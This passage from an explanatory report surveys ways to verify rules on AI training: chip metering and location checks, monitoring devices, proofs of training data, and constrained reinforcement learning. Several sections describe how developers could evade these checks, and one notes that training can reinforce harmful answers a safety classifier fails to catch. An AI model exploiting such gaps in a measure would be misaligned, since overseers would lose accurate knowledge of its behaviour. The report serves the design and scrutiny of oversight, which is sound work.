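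A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses a separate "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that go in or out. It can therefore count operations, avoid counting the same work twice, and record hashes of the training data. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single successful attack defeats it. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. FlexHEG's designers expect that high physical security could take several years.

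The cheapest design would adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. These counters were designed for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware, so they offer the weakest protection against cheating. Ansari recommends the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and sealed enclosures for treaties.

A meter alone does not enforce a limit on one training run. Suppose a regulator divides an allowance of 10^25 FLOP equally among 10,000 H100 chips. The developer could use the whole allowance on one run or split it among ten runs of 10^24 FLOP each, and answering users' queries would also count against it. To enforce a limit on each run, the regulator would need the meters to record which run each operation belonged to.

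### Where a chip is

Export controls depend on where chips end up, which a seller can't easily check after the sale. One method uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d has an upper limit:

d ≤ c · t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the round-trip time. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An answer from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

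Slow equipment or indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area where the chip could be. A verifier could calculate a smaller area by assuming that signals travel at their speed in optical fibre, about two-thirds of the speed of light, but an operator with a faster radio link could then make a chip appear closer than it is.

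Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version of location verification would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. It would reveal only a chip's general location. Its main weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can make another computer answer from the approved location while the real chip is elsewhere. If a chip doesn't answer, it may be in a smuggler's data centre or switched off, and someone may have to go and check.

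### Evidence from outside the chip

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of the problems of trusting the AI chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A monitoring device can be much simpler and use older manufacturing methods, so rival states could inspect it or build it together. Harack and colleagues think that some devices might be ready after several months of focused work, while a new feature inside AI chips would take years to spread. But Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring could require a device for every AI chip, or millions in total.

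Network taps copy data that passes between machines. In a large training run, this traffic includes gradients and the small programs that tell the chips what to do. A tap on a server might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but would have to handle about ten times as much data and connect to proprietary hardware. The verifier would then have to show that the traffic came only from the declared job, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because they cannot read the encrypted data that passes between Blackwell or Rubin chips unless the operator shares the keys.

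Power meters are simpler to install, but their readings are harder to interpret. In principle, the number of operations N follows from the power P and the chip's efficiency e, in operations per joule:

N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

However, e depends on the type of calculation, how often the chip uses its memory, and the chip's temperature. Baker and colleagues show how a developer could exploit this. Suppose server 1's power readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and server 2's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 of A on server 1 and 100 of B on server 2. In fact, server 1 did 200 of B and server 2 did 200 of A, so half the work is hidden. The verifier could reject declarations that divide the jobs this inefficiently.

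Alternatively, the verifier could use the meters only to count active chip-hours, and work out how many the declared jobs should have needed. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 5.6 million H100 chip-hours at 50% utilisation, or 7 million at 40%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieves 50%, the developer can hide 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier that assumes 50% could wrongly suspect an honest developer who manages only 40% of hiding the same amount.

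None of these devices can detect an undeclared data centre. To find one, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can now spread training across several sites. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant class of chips in 2023, which makes new chips easier to register. Tracing the millions of existing chips would be much harder.

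Inspectors can check samples from the registry, look for tampered seals and hidden power cables, and install cameras. Like nuclear inspectors, they can also visit during construction to check a data centre for concealed rooms. Governments could begin inspections now, without new technology. But inspections are labour-intensive, and inspectors learn little about what chips have computed by counting them.

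### Checking secrets without taking them away

Baker and colleagues propose checking secret models, code and data in "trusted clusters", a version of the jointly trusted computers that Shavit suggested for replay. The verifier supplies and secures the machines so that the developer can't rig the tests. The developer controls everything that leaves the site, and can block radio signals and make sure that departing staff carry no storage devices. If the only permitted output is "pass" or "fail", the verifier can't use it to extract a model of hundreds of gigabytes.

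Harack and colleagues describe a similar data centre that the parties would build and secure together. As in Shavit's plan, the developer would first commit to its code, data and weights and reveal the originals only inside the shared centre. Software there would run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips, from new network devices that commit to all the traffic in a data centre, or from both. Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable this way, although they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of the network devices are unknown. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, because states would resist close inspection.

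The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing for safety evaluations in a small pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The parties wanted to cooperate, so the pilot did not test whether the method would withstand a hostile state.

### From checking to stopping

Metering can enforce limits on a chip's use if the chip needs permission to keep running. Ansari describes a RAND proposal called offline licensing, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way. Petrie's security blocks would go further, because a block whose allowance runs out halts the circuitry it controls and the chip stops working properly.

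The licensing authority could decline to renew a chip's licence, for instance if the chip failed a location check, instead of sending a shutdown command that a smuggler could block. However, a technical fault or political dispute at the authority could also halt lawful work.

Engineers could instead restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. Such a group could still answer users, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabyte per second, a limit that US officials have considered, would take over 13 minutes.

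Newer training methods weaken this restriction by exchanging data less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can scale to match the largest training runs.

Multi-party approval would let a large run start only after several parties had signed a cryptographic authorisation, as some nuclear procedures require two people to act together. Ansari found no prototype. Designers would have to decide who holds the keys, how to replace a lost one, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

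### Who controls the switch?

If one country's government can disable chips anywhere, every country that imports them depends on that government's goodwill. This sovereignty objection applies mainly to the United States, which dominates the design of advanced AI chips. Nuclear verification offers little precedent for this power, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities with states' consent and can't switch them off. FlexHEG's designers concede that fully automatic on-chip checks are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

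The usual reply is to share control, for instance by requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve each licence. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. Under majority rule, an outvoted state can still lose the use of its chips. If every government must agree to disable a chip, a state that breaks the rules can veto the decision.

Baker and colleagues suggest a less intrusive arrangement that gives the verifier information but no veto. The inspected state would issue its own licences from a small, known set of its chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The state could keep all its chips running, but it could not secretly license a hidden data centre. It would need backup licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the main ones. This seems the most promising answer to the sovereignty objection, although it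 leaves any punishment to diplomacy.

Monitoring devices also threaten privacy, since a network tap could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, take random samples apart, and keep the devices off the internet. They would also monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exclude most universities and small companies. Distributed training could make this limit harder to keep. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a treaty would have to cover small sites too.

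A licensing system could also concentrate power within a country. Ansari warns that leading AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse control over computing. Confidential tests do little to reduce either risk, because both concern who may use the chips. Independent courts or several licensing bodies might help, but a government intent on abuse could weaken them.

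There is also the practical objection that no chip can withstand every attack by a state that owns it. Ansari replies that chips need only be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later. This answer works well for meters and logs. If an operator breaks a seal in March and an inspector finds it in June, the other parties can respond once they learn that the records can't be trusted. The answer is weaker for off-switches. An operator who disables one can use the chip immediately, so an off-switch has to resist tampering for as long as the prohibited work would take.

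Tamper evidence also fails if someone builds a flaw into every chip at the factory, since there is no broken seal to find. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, which are too slow and costly to repeat thousands of times. Inspectors facing such a flaw would have to rely on monitoring devices from a different supplier.

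## Can a developer prove what data a model was trained on?

A sealed meter could count every operation in a training run without showing what data the developer used. The second clause of the hypothetical rule, which excludes a named dataset, depends on that data. To prove compliance, the developer would have to establish three claims:

1. It has described its dataset accurately.
2. It trained this model on that dataset.
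3. It used nothing else.

Suppose the excluded dataset is a collection of dangerous biological sequences. A developer could accurately describe a harmless dataset but train the model on a different one. It could also train the model on the harmless dataset and add the dangerous sequences in a few later batches. Most tools support only one or two of the three claims, and the third is the hardest to establish.

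### Summaries, audits and signed records

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content (European Commission, quoted in Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce this duty. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they follow EU copyright rules. One aim is to help copyright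 holders find out whether a developer may have used their work.

A provider that answers such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. This gives the provider a reason to be honest, but someone still has to notice the error, and outsiders can't check a summary against files that only the developer holds.

Auditors can examine public datasets directly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites a large audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections. When labels are missing or ambiguous, even an honest developer may describe its data wrongly.

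Signed records make descriptions harder to alter. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, publishes a format for "Content Credentials", which are signed records of where a file came from. Each credential contains a hash of the file. Some cameras already attach credentials to photographs. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to datasets and models. A dataset's credential can list every file with its hash, and a model's credential can list the dataset as an "ingredient". A fine-tuned model has two main ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. A developer can also issue a credential for each checkpoint, listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since then.

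Credentials can also protect a bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. Version 2.3 of SPDX, a common format for these lists, did not include signatures, so an attacker could change the list. C2PA suggests signing it.

A valid signature shows who vouched for a record, but the record may have been false from the start, as with a hash-chained log. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a related weakness in photographs. Cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature, so the editing software has to sign the new version, and anyone who compromises that software can sign a fake.

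Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that even releasing a model's code, data and weights would not prove that the code and data produced the weights, because repeating the training would give different weights.

### Committing to a million documents

A developer can fix the contents of a dataset without publishing them by using a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose there are four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pair codes together:

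root = H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that C is in the dataset, it gives the verifier C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. If the developer had changed any document, the root would be different.

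Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2^20 (1,048,576) documents, so proving that any one of them is included takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes.

Proving that a document is absent is harder, because a path through the tree shows only the leaf at its end. The developer could reveal every leaf, or it could sort the leaves by hash. Suppose the hashes are 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the excluded document's hash is 47. The developer shows that 31 and 58 are next to each other, so 47 can't be between them. With a million documents, this takes two paths, or about 40 hashes. The verifier also needs assurance that the whole tree is sorted, since otherwise 47 could be somewhere else.

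Even then, the proof covers only exact copies. If the developer adds a space to a dangerous sequence, its hash changes completely and the original appears to be absent. Finding altered copies, translations or extracts requires searching the documents rather than their hashes. Approved software could do this on a jointly trusted cluster, as Shavit proposed for replay.

A proof of exclusion also covers only the dataset the developer committed to. The developer could commit to a clean dataset, prove that the sequences are not in it, and still train on them from another disk. According to Reuel and colleagues, proving that a developer did not use a given dataset or sample is an open problem.

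Testing a finished model can't reliably establish what data it was trained on. In membership inference, a tester looks for signs that a model has seen a particular document, such as an unusually low loss on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites research showing that these tests can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a developer used a particular record, especially for large models. The paper argues that developers should instead commit to their data before training.

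### Testing whether the data produced the model

A Merkle root does not connect the documents to any particular model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to do this, called proof of training data. As in Shavit's scheme, the developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run. The verifier should almost always accept a true transcript and reject one that names a different dataset.

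Like Shavit, Choi and colleagues wanted to catch even developers who would spend more on a false training record than on the training itself. They present their tests as a starting point and do not claim to have proved them secure.

Their first defence stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model. A forger might choose convenient starting weights, or invent data that pushes the weights towards the finished ones. Under the protocol, the dataset itself determines the starting weights and the order of the data, through a code called a seed:

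s = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

Here d1 to dn are the documents, H is a hash function, and r is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed s into starting weights and a data order. If the developer later changes one character of a document, the seed changes, and the declared order no longer matches the checkpoints.

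The second defence relies on memorisation. A model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the difference fades as training continues. The verifier measures it as

M(d, W) = A(W) − L(d, W)

where L(d, W) is the loss on document d with weights W, and A(W) is the average loss on documents held out of training. Suppose the average is 3.20 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one training document falls from 3.20 to 3.05. Its memorisation score rises from 0 to 0.15. The verifier looks for such a rise at the checkpoint just after the developer claims to have used the document. The seed also determines which documents are held out, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

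The verifier can also look for unusually large changes in the weights and replay suspicious segments. Choi and colleagues tested these methods against four kinds of deception:

| Deception | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A large jump in the weights, and memorisation of earlier data that stops abruptly at the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to make that jump look gradual | No sign that the invented checkpoints memorised the declared data |
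| Claiming data that the developer skipped | Too many declared documents with little memorisation |
| Adding undeclared data | An unusual jump in the weights, followed by a replay that does not match |

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting replay.

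Undeclared data is the hardest to detect because the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, replay detected undeclared program code equal to 5% of the data between two checkpoints. That code was about 25 million tokens, but a collection of dangerous sequences could be much smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

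The protocol also can't cover reinforcement learning, because the seed requires all the data in advance. It therefore only partly covers the second clause, which applies to every stage of training. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and access to the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping this confidential material in a jointly trusted cluster like Shavit's.

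### Proving compliance with a data policy

Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the data secret. With ZKAudit, a developer first proves that it trained a model on a committed dataset, then proves the answer to an auditor's question about the data or the model. Balan and colleagues report costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for the most expensive audit, but describe the models such proofs could handle as limited.

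*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds a written data policy to the proof. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting model, the Merkle root of the dataset, and a hash of a manifest listing the permitted sources, licences and training settings. Each leaf of the tree covers one example and its labels for source, licence and preparation. For every update, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed set and that the weights changed as declared. The system combines these proofs into one that covers every update from the starting model to the finished one, so the developer cannot include an undeclared update.

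The policy can also limit how much of each kind of data the developer uses. One test policy allowed at most 600 medical examples and 900 financial ones in each pass through the data. In the tests, the system enforced these limits without revealing which examples were in a batch.

The system proves only updates to adapters. Costs depend on the adapter's rank, which determines its size:

| Measure | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
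|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one update | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Time to check the final proof | 0.18 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Loss of accuracy in predicting text (rise in perplexity) | 2.2% | 2.9% |

One pass through the larger training set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 updates. At rank 8, proving them one after another would take about 15 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes. That time and proof size look practical for a company that wants to prove a modest fine-tuning run. However, the paper does not name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to know how the system would perform on a leading model.

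For fine-tuning, this comes closest to establishing the third claim, because every update must use committed data. It doesn't establish what data the base model was trained on, and it depends on accurate labels. If the developer labels a medical example as "general", the example won't count toward the medical limit, and the limit will appear to hold.

Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a hardware alternative built by the security start-up Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. AICert uses attestation by a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to produce a signed certificate that links the training code and data to the finished weights. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

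The 2024 demonstration covered only fine-tuning, used public data, and required an account with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. No third party had audited the system, and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. Its certificate can't show that the data was harmless or properly licensed, so someone would have to inspect the data to check.

Developers also process data between collecting it and training on it. They remove duplicates, filter documents and convert files into a form the training program can read. Balan and colleagues found that existing systems could not fully verify this step, and that nobody had built a verifiable pipeline from raw data to a model's answers. A developer could therefore have valid credentials for its original files and a valid proof of training on the prepared data, but no proof that the prepared data came from those files.

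| Tool | Is the description accurate? | Did this model train on the data? | Was nothing else used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Developer's word | Developer's word | Developer's word |
| Signed credentials | Reveal later changes, but not false entries | Developer's signed statement | Developer's signed statement |
| Merkle commitment | Fixes the contents for later checks | No evidence | Can show absence from the committed set only |
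| Proof of training data | Verifier can inspect the data | Statistical evidence and replay | Detects large additions, may miss small ones |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Depends on the developer's labels | Proof for the adapter | Proof for the adapter, but not the base model |
| AICert | Someone must inspect the data | Signed evidence for fine-tuning | Signed evidence for fine-tuning, if the machine is secure |

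### When the records are incomplete

Even with accurate records, a developer has to work out which training examples are affected when the rules change, such as when a writer withdraws permission or a regulator adds a dataset to an excluded list. Many provenance systems store links between examples, their sources and the rules that allowed them, so that a program can follow the links from a changed rule to the examples it affects.

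*Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) argues that nobody can ever prove from such a record alone that it is complete. If an example depends on a rule but nobody recorded the link, a search of the record will return exactly the same result as it would if the dependency did not exist.

Salas illustrated this with 80 artificial training examples and six rule changes. Testing every example against every change gave 480 combinations, of which 40 were no longer valid. With all the links in place, a search of the record selected 56 combinations, including all 40 invalid ones. Salas then removed one important link for each rule change, and the search found only 34.

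Each of the six resulting packages of data and records still contained an invalid example, but all six passed the integrity checks because the hashes and receipts still matched. A separate check tested every remaining example against the new rule and rejected all six. When Salas removed unimportant links instead, all six passed both checks.

Those six packages used simple stand-ins for trained models. A separate test used real adapters for Qwen3-14B, a language model with about 14 billion parameters. One adapter was trained on outdated answers in 32 cases and another on current ones, yet both produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs. The test results therefore did not reveal the difference in training data, which was visible in the training files.

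The numbers are weak evidence of how often real records are incomplete, because one researcher designed both the examples and the checks. But the argument doesn't depend on the numbers, and it applies to any provenance record. The remedy works only when someone can test each example against a clear rule, and it doesn't cover data that the developer left out of the files.

### The case for governing data

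Given these difficulties, regulators might prefer to concentrate on compute. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that this would neglect a useful point of control. Limits on compute restrict how much training a developer can do, but not what the model learns. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities after the model has acquired them. If developers removed the relevant material beforehand, a model might never acquire some of those abilities. They propose five main measures:

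- People who produce dangerous data would insert canary tokens, unique strings that can reveal later use. If a model can complete one, its developer probably trained it on that data.
- Developers would have to filter harmful material out of their training data.
- Above a set threshold, developers and data vendors would disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator.
- Developers and vendors would strengthen security for datasets and for the programs that generate synthetic data.
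- Vendors would verify who was requesting certain datasets and report this to the government.

A shortage of training data could make these measures more effective. Larger models need more data, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite estimates that developers could run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then depend more on data vendors, whom governments can regulate.

Data lacks most of the properties that make chips easy to control. One developer can use a dataset without using it up for others, and copying it costs almost nothing. Once a file is online, it is hard to stop people from getting it. A dangerous dataset may fit on a hard drive, which is much easier to hide than a data centre. Attackers can also plant harmful material on websites that developers are likely to collect data from.

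Synthetic data weakens the argument from scarcity, because a developer can produce it privately without a vendor. In 2024, Hausenloy and colleagues did not yet consider it a viable replacement for human data, but expected it might become the main source. A developer could also use synthetic data to get around a rule excluding certain sequences, by training an undeclared model on them and having it generate the declared dataset. A search of that dataset for the original sequences might find nothing.

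Filtering is difficult even for a cooperative developer. People disagree about what is harmful, and a model may need examples of racist writing to recognise and counter it. Some abilities may also not come from particular examples, so removing the obvious documents might not remove the ability.

These objections are strongest against attempts to control ordinary web text, which is already widely available. Rules are more likely to work for specialised data that few organisations hold, such as unpublished laboratory results, because those organisations can check who receives it before copies spread. A vendor's sales records would also give a verifier evidence that did not come from the developer. A record of the developer buying the excluded dataset would give an inspector good reason to look for it, though the developer could have obtained a copy elsewhere even if there were no record of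 a sale.

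## Can limits be built into training itself?

A developer can write a limit on unwanted behaviour into the training program, so that the program increases reward only within that limit. The third clause of the hypothetical rule describes such a limit by requiring a measured safety cost to stay under a set level throughout reinforcement learning. Developers can also set limits outside the program, such as a ceiling on compute or a requirement that named people approve a run before it continues.

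### Reward, cost and a multiplier

Constrained optimisation is training that maximises one quantity while keeping another within a set limit. In reinforcement learning, both quantities are usually averages over the model's answers:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the reward for an answer, C is its cost, d is the limit, and E is the expected value, or average. If a classifier gives each harmful answer a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0, a limit of 0.01 permits one harmful answer in a hundred.

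A gradient update needs a single number to improve, so the program has to combine reward and cost. The usual way is a formula called the Lagrangian:

F(w, λ) = E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

The weights are w, and λ is the multiplier, which sets how much reward the program will give up to avoid one unit of cost. The program first changes the weights to increase F. It then measures the average cost and adjusts the multiplier:

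λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[C] − d))

Here η is a step size. When the cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and the next change to the weights puts more emphasis on reducing cost. When the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, though never below zero.

Two simpler methods are a fixed penalty and projection. With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses λ once and doesn't change it. With projection, the program checks after each update whether the result lies inside an allowed set and, if it doesn't, moves it to the nearest point in the set.

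### A worked example

Suppose a number x describes how readily a model goes along with risky requests. The reward is 10x − x², the cost is x, and the cost limit is 3. Without the limit, the reward peaks at x = 5, where its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero.

A fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost changes the objective to 8x − x², which peaks at x = 4 and breaks the limit. A penalty of 4 would give x = 3, but a developer can't easily know that in advance, and the right penalty changes with the reward. If the reward became 12x − x², a penalty of 4 would give x = 4, and the developer would need 6 instead.

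If the multiplier is adjustable, the program can find its right value without the developer's help. In the table, the program finds the best x for the current multiplier, then raises the multiplier by the amount that the result exceeds the limit.

| Round | Multiplier | Best x | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
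| 5 | 3.75 | 3.125 | 0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 4 and x approaches 3, but x is above the limit in every round. A developer who trained this way would breach the third clause from the first round, even if the finished model were acceptable. Starting with a multiplier of 6 would avoid the breach, because x would go from 2 to 2.5 to 2.75 and approach the limit from below, but reward would be lower in the early rounds.

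Projection would also keep x at or below 3 after every update, which is easy with one number. But a language model has billions of weights, and nobody can describe all the settings of those weights that produce few enough harmful answers, so a program can't find the nearest one. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on penalties and multipliers to limit a language model's behaviour.

The multiplier could also be useful to an inspector. At x = 3 the reward is 21, and at x = 3.1 it is 21.39, so near the limit each extra unit of cost adds about 4 units of reward. A high multiplier in a training log is a sign that the developer has a lot to gain from a looser limit, or from a measure that misses some of the cost.

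### When the measure is wrong

Suppose the classifier detects only three-quarters of the true cost, so a true cost of x is measured as 0.75x. The limit of 3 then allows x to reach 4, and training settles there. The measured cost meets the limit exactly, but the true cost is a third above it.

Neither replay nor a cryptographic proof would reveal this error, because the program applied the limit correctly. To find it, someone would have to measure the same answers in another way.

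The gap between measured and actual harm can also grow in real training. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that earn a high reward and that the classifier rates low for harm, including harmful answers it fails to recognise. The model may produce more of these answers as training continues. A regulator that sets the limit but lets the developer choose the classifier therefore gives the developer most of the control. The regulator could instead keep a second classifier secret and run it on a random sample of answers saved during training.

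### Averages and the worst case

A limit on average cost restricts how often severe harm can occur, but doesn't rule it out. If costs are never negative and their average is at most d, then

P(C ≥ c) ≤ d / c

for any positive level c. With a limit of 0.01, at most one answer in 10,000 can have a cost of 100 or more. For a model that gives a billion answers, that is still up to 100,000 answers, and the limit puts no ceiling on how bad any one of them can be, provided the worst are rare enough.

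Harm can also be concentrated in one subject. If 0.5% of the training prompts are about making a pathogen, the model could answer every one of them harmfully and all other prompts harmlessly. Under the classifier that gives each harmful answer a cost of 1, its average cost would be 0.005, half the limit. After release, a person who asked only about making pathogens would get a harmful answer every time.

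A developer could instead limit the average harm score of the worst 1% of answers, a measure known as conditional value at risk. In the pathogen example that average is 0.5, which makes the problem obvious. The drawback is that the estimate depends on very few answers, only ten in a batch of 1,000.

### Constrained training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its predictions supply the reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost and an adjustable multiplier to this method in *Safe RLHF*. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model also learned from labels marking individual answers as safe or unsafe, so that a cost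 above zero meant a harmful answer.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Between rounds, they looked for new prompts that still drew harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the fixed penalties the researchers tried.

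Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the average cost to make training practical. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) criticised this change in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Costs can be negative, so a very cautious answer with a cost of −3 can offset a harmful one with a cost of 2, an effect they called "safety compensation". Their method penalises each prompt on which the model breaks the limit and gives no credit for extra caution on other prompts. In their tests, it made the model safer on nearly all prompts.

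Another weakness is that a developer measures a model's average harm score on a sample, which may by chance make the model look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the model against a stricter limit than the real one, then testing it on prompts held back from training. The model passes only if a cautious upper estimate of its average harm score is within the real limit. This keeps the chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit at or below a level chosen beforehand.

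An outsider could repeat that final test with the finished model, the cost model and a fresh set of prompts, without seeing the training data. But the guarantee depends on the cost model's accuracy and holds only for prompts like those in the test. It also covers only the finished model, while the rule's third clause covers the training run. All three groups worked with models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so their results provide little evidence of how well the methods control the largest models.

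### Treating constraints as governance

Some researchers have proposed limits on training updates as a form of governance in their own right. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, consider a system that assigns each task to one of several AI agents and learns from the results. If an agent does well, the system picks it more often. Their concern is that one agent could end up taking every decision. They use projection to prevent this:

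θ(t+1) = Π(θ(t) + α · r(t) · ∇log π(t))

The settings θ determine how likely the system is to pick each agent, and π is the probability of the agent it picked. The reward r is +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one, α is the step size, and Π is the projection onto the allowed set. Suppose no agent may receive more than 70% of the tasks, and an update would raise one of two agents' shares from 68% to 74%. The program sets the shares to 70% and 30%, records the intervention, and raises an alert or blocks the system.

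De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the bank Santander, tested the idea in several financial scenarios. Without limits, learning repeatedly led the system to rely on a single agent, especially when the step size was large. Adding limits kept that concentration within bounds, and the system still improved.

Projection works here because the allowed set is simple. Anyone can check whether a share is above 70%. The experiments also assumed an evaluator that always judges results correctly, which removes the measurement problem that makes limits on a language model's behaviour so hard to trust. The paper describes the limits as external because the learning process can't change them, but the company that runs the system still could. An auditor with the settings and the log could check that every update stayed within the allowed set, which most training methods don't make possible.

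A more ambitious proposal would regulate which abilities a model develops. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, measure how much of each training update goes towards each ability:

share(i) = |∇K(i) · g| / Σ(j) |∇K(j) · g|

Here K(i) is the model's score on ability i, g is the gradient of the training loss, and the sum covers all the abilities being considered. If there are three abilities, with values of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. An institution could then cap a dangerous ability's share or reserve a minimum for a neglected one.

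Shu and Wei call the paper primarily theoretical and list predictions that others could test. They accept that there is no single correct way to define the abilities, so whoever chose the definitions would control much of the result. Their analysis also shows that training one ability can improve another. A cap on hacking skills might achieve little if ordinary programming practice improved them too. And because the cap applies to a share of training, a developer could get round it by training for longer. For example, 10% of a run twice as long provides about as much training as 20% of the original. The proposal is useful to regulators as a way to think about training, but they could not yet write it into a rule.

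### Caps on compute and restrictions on graders

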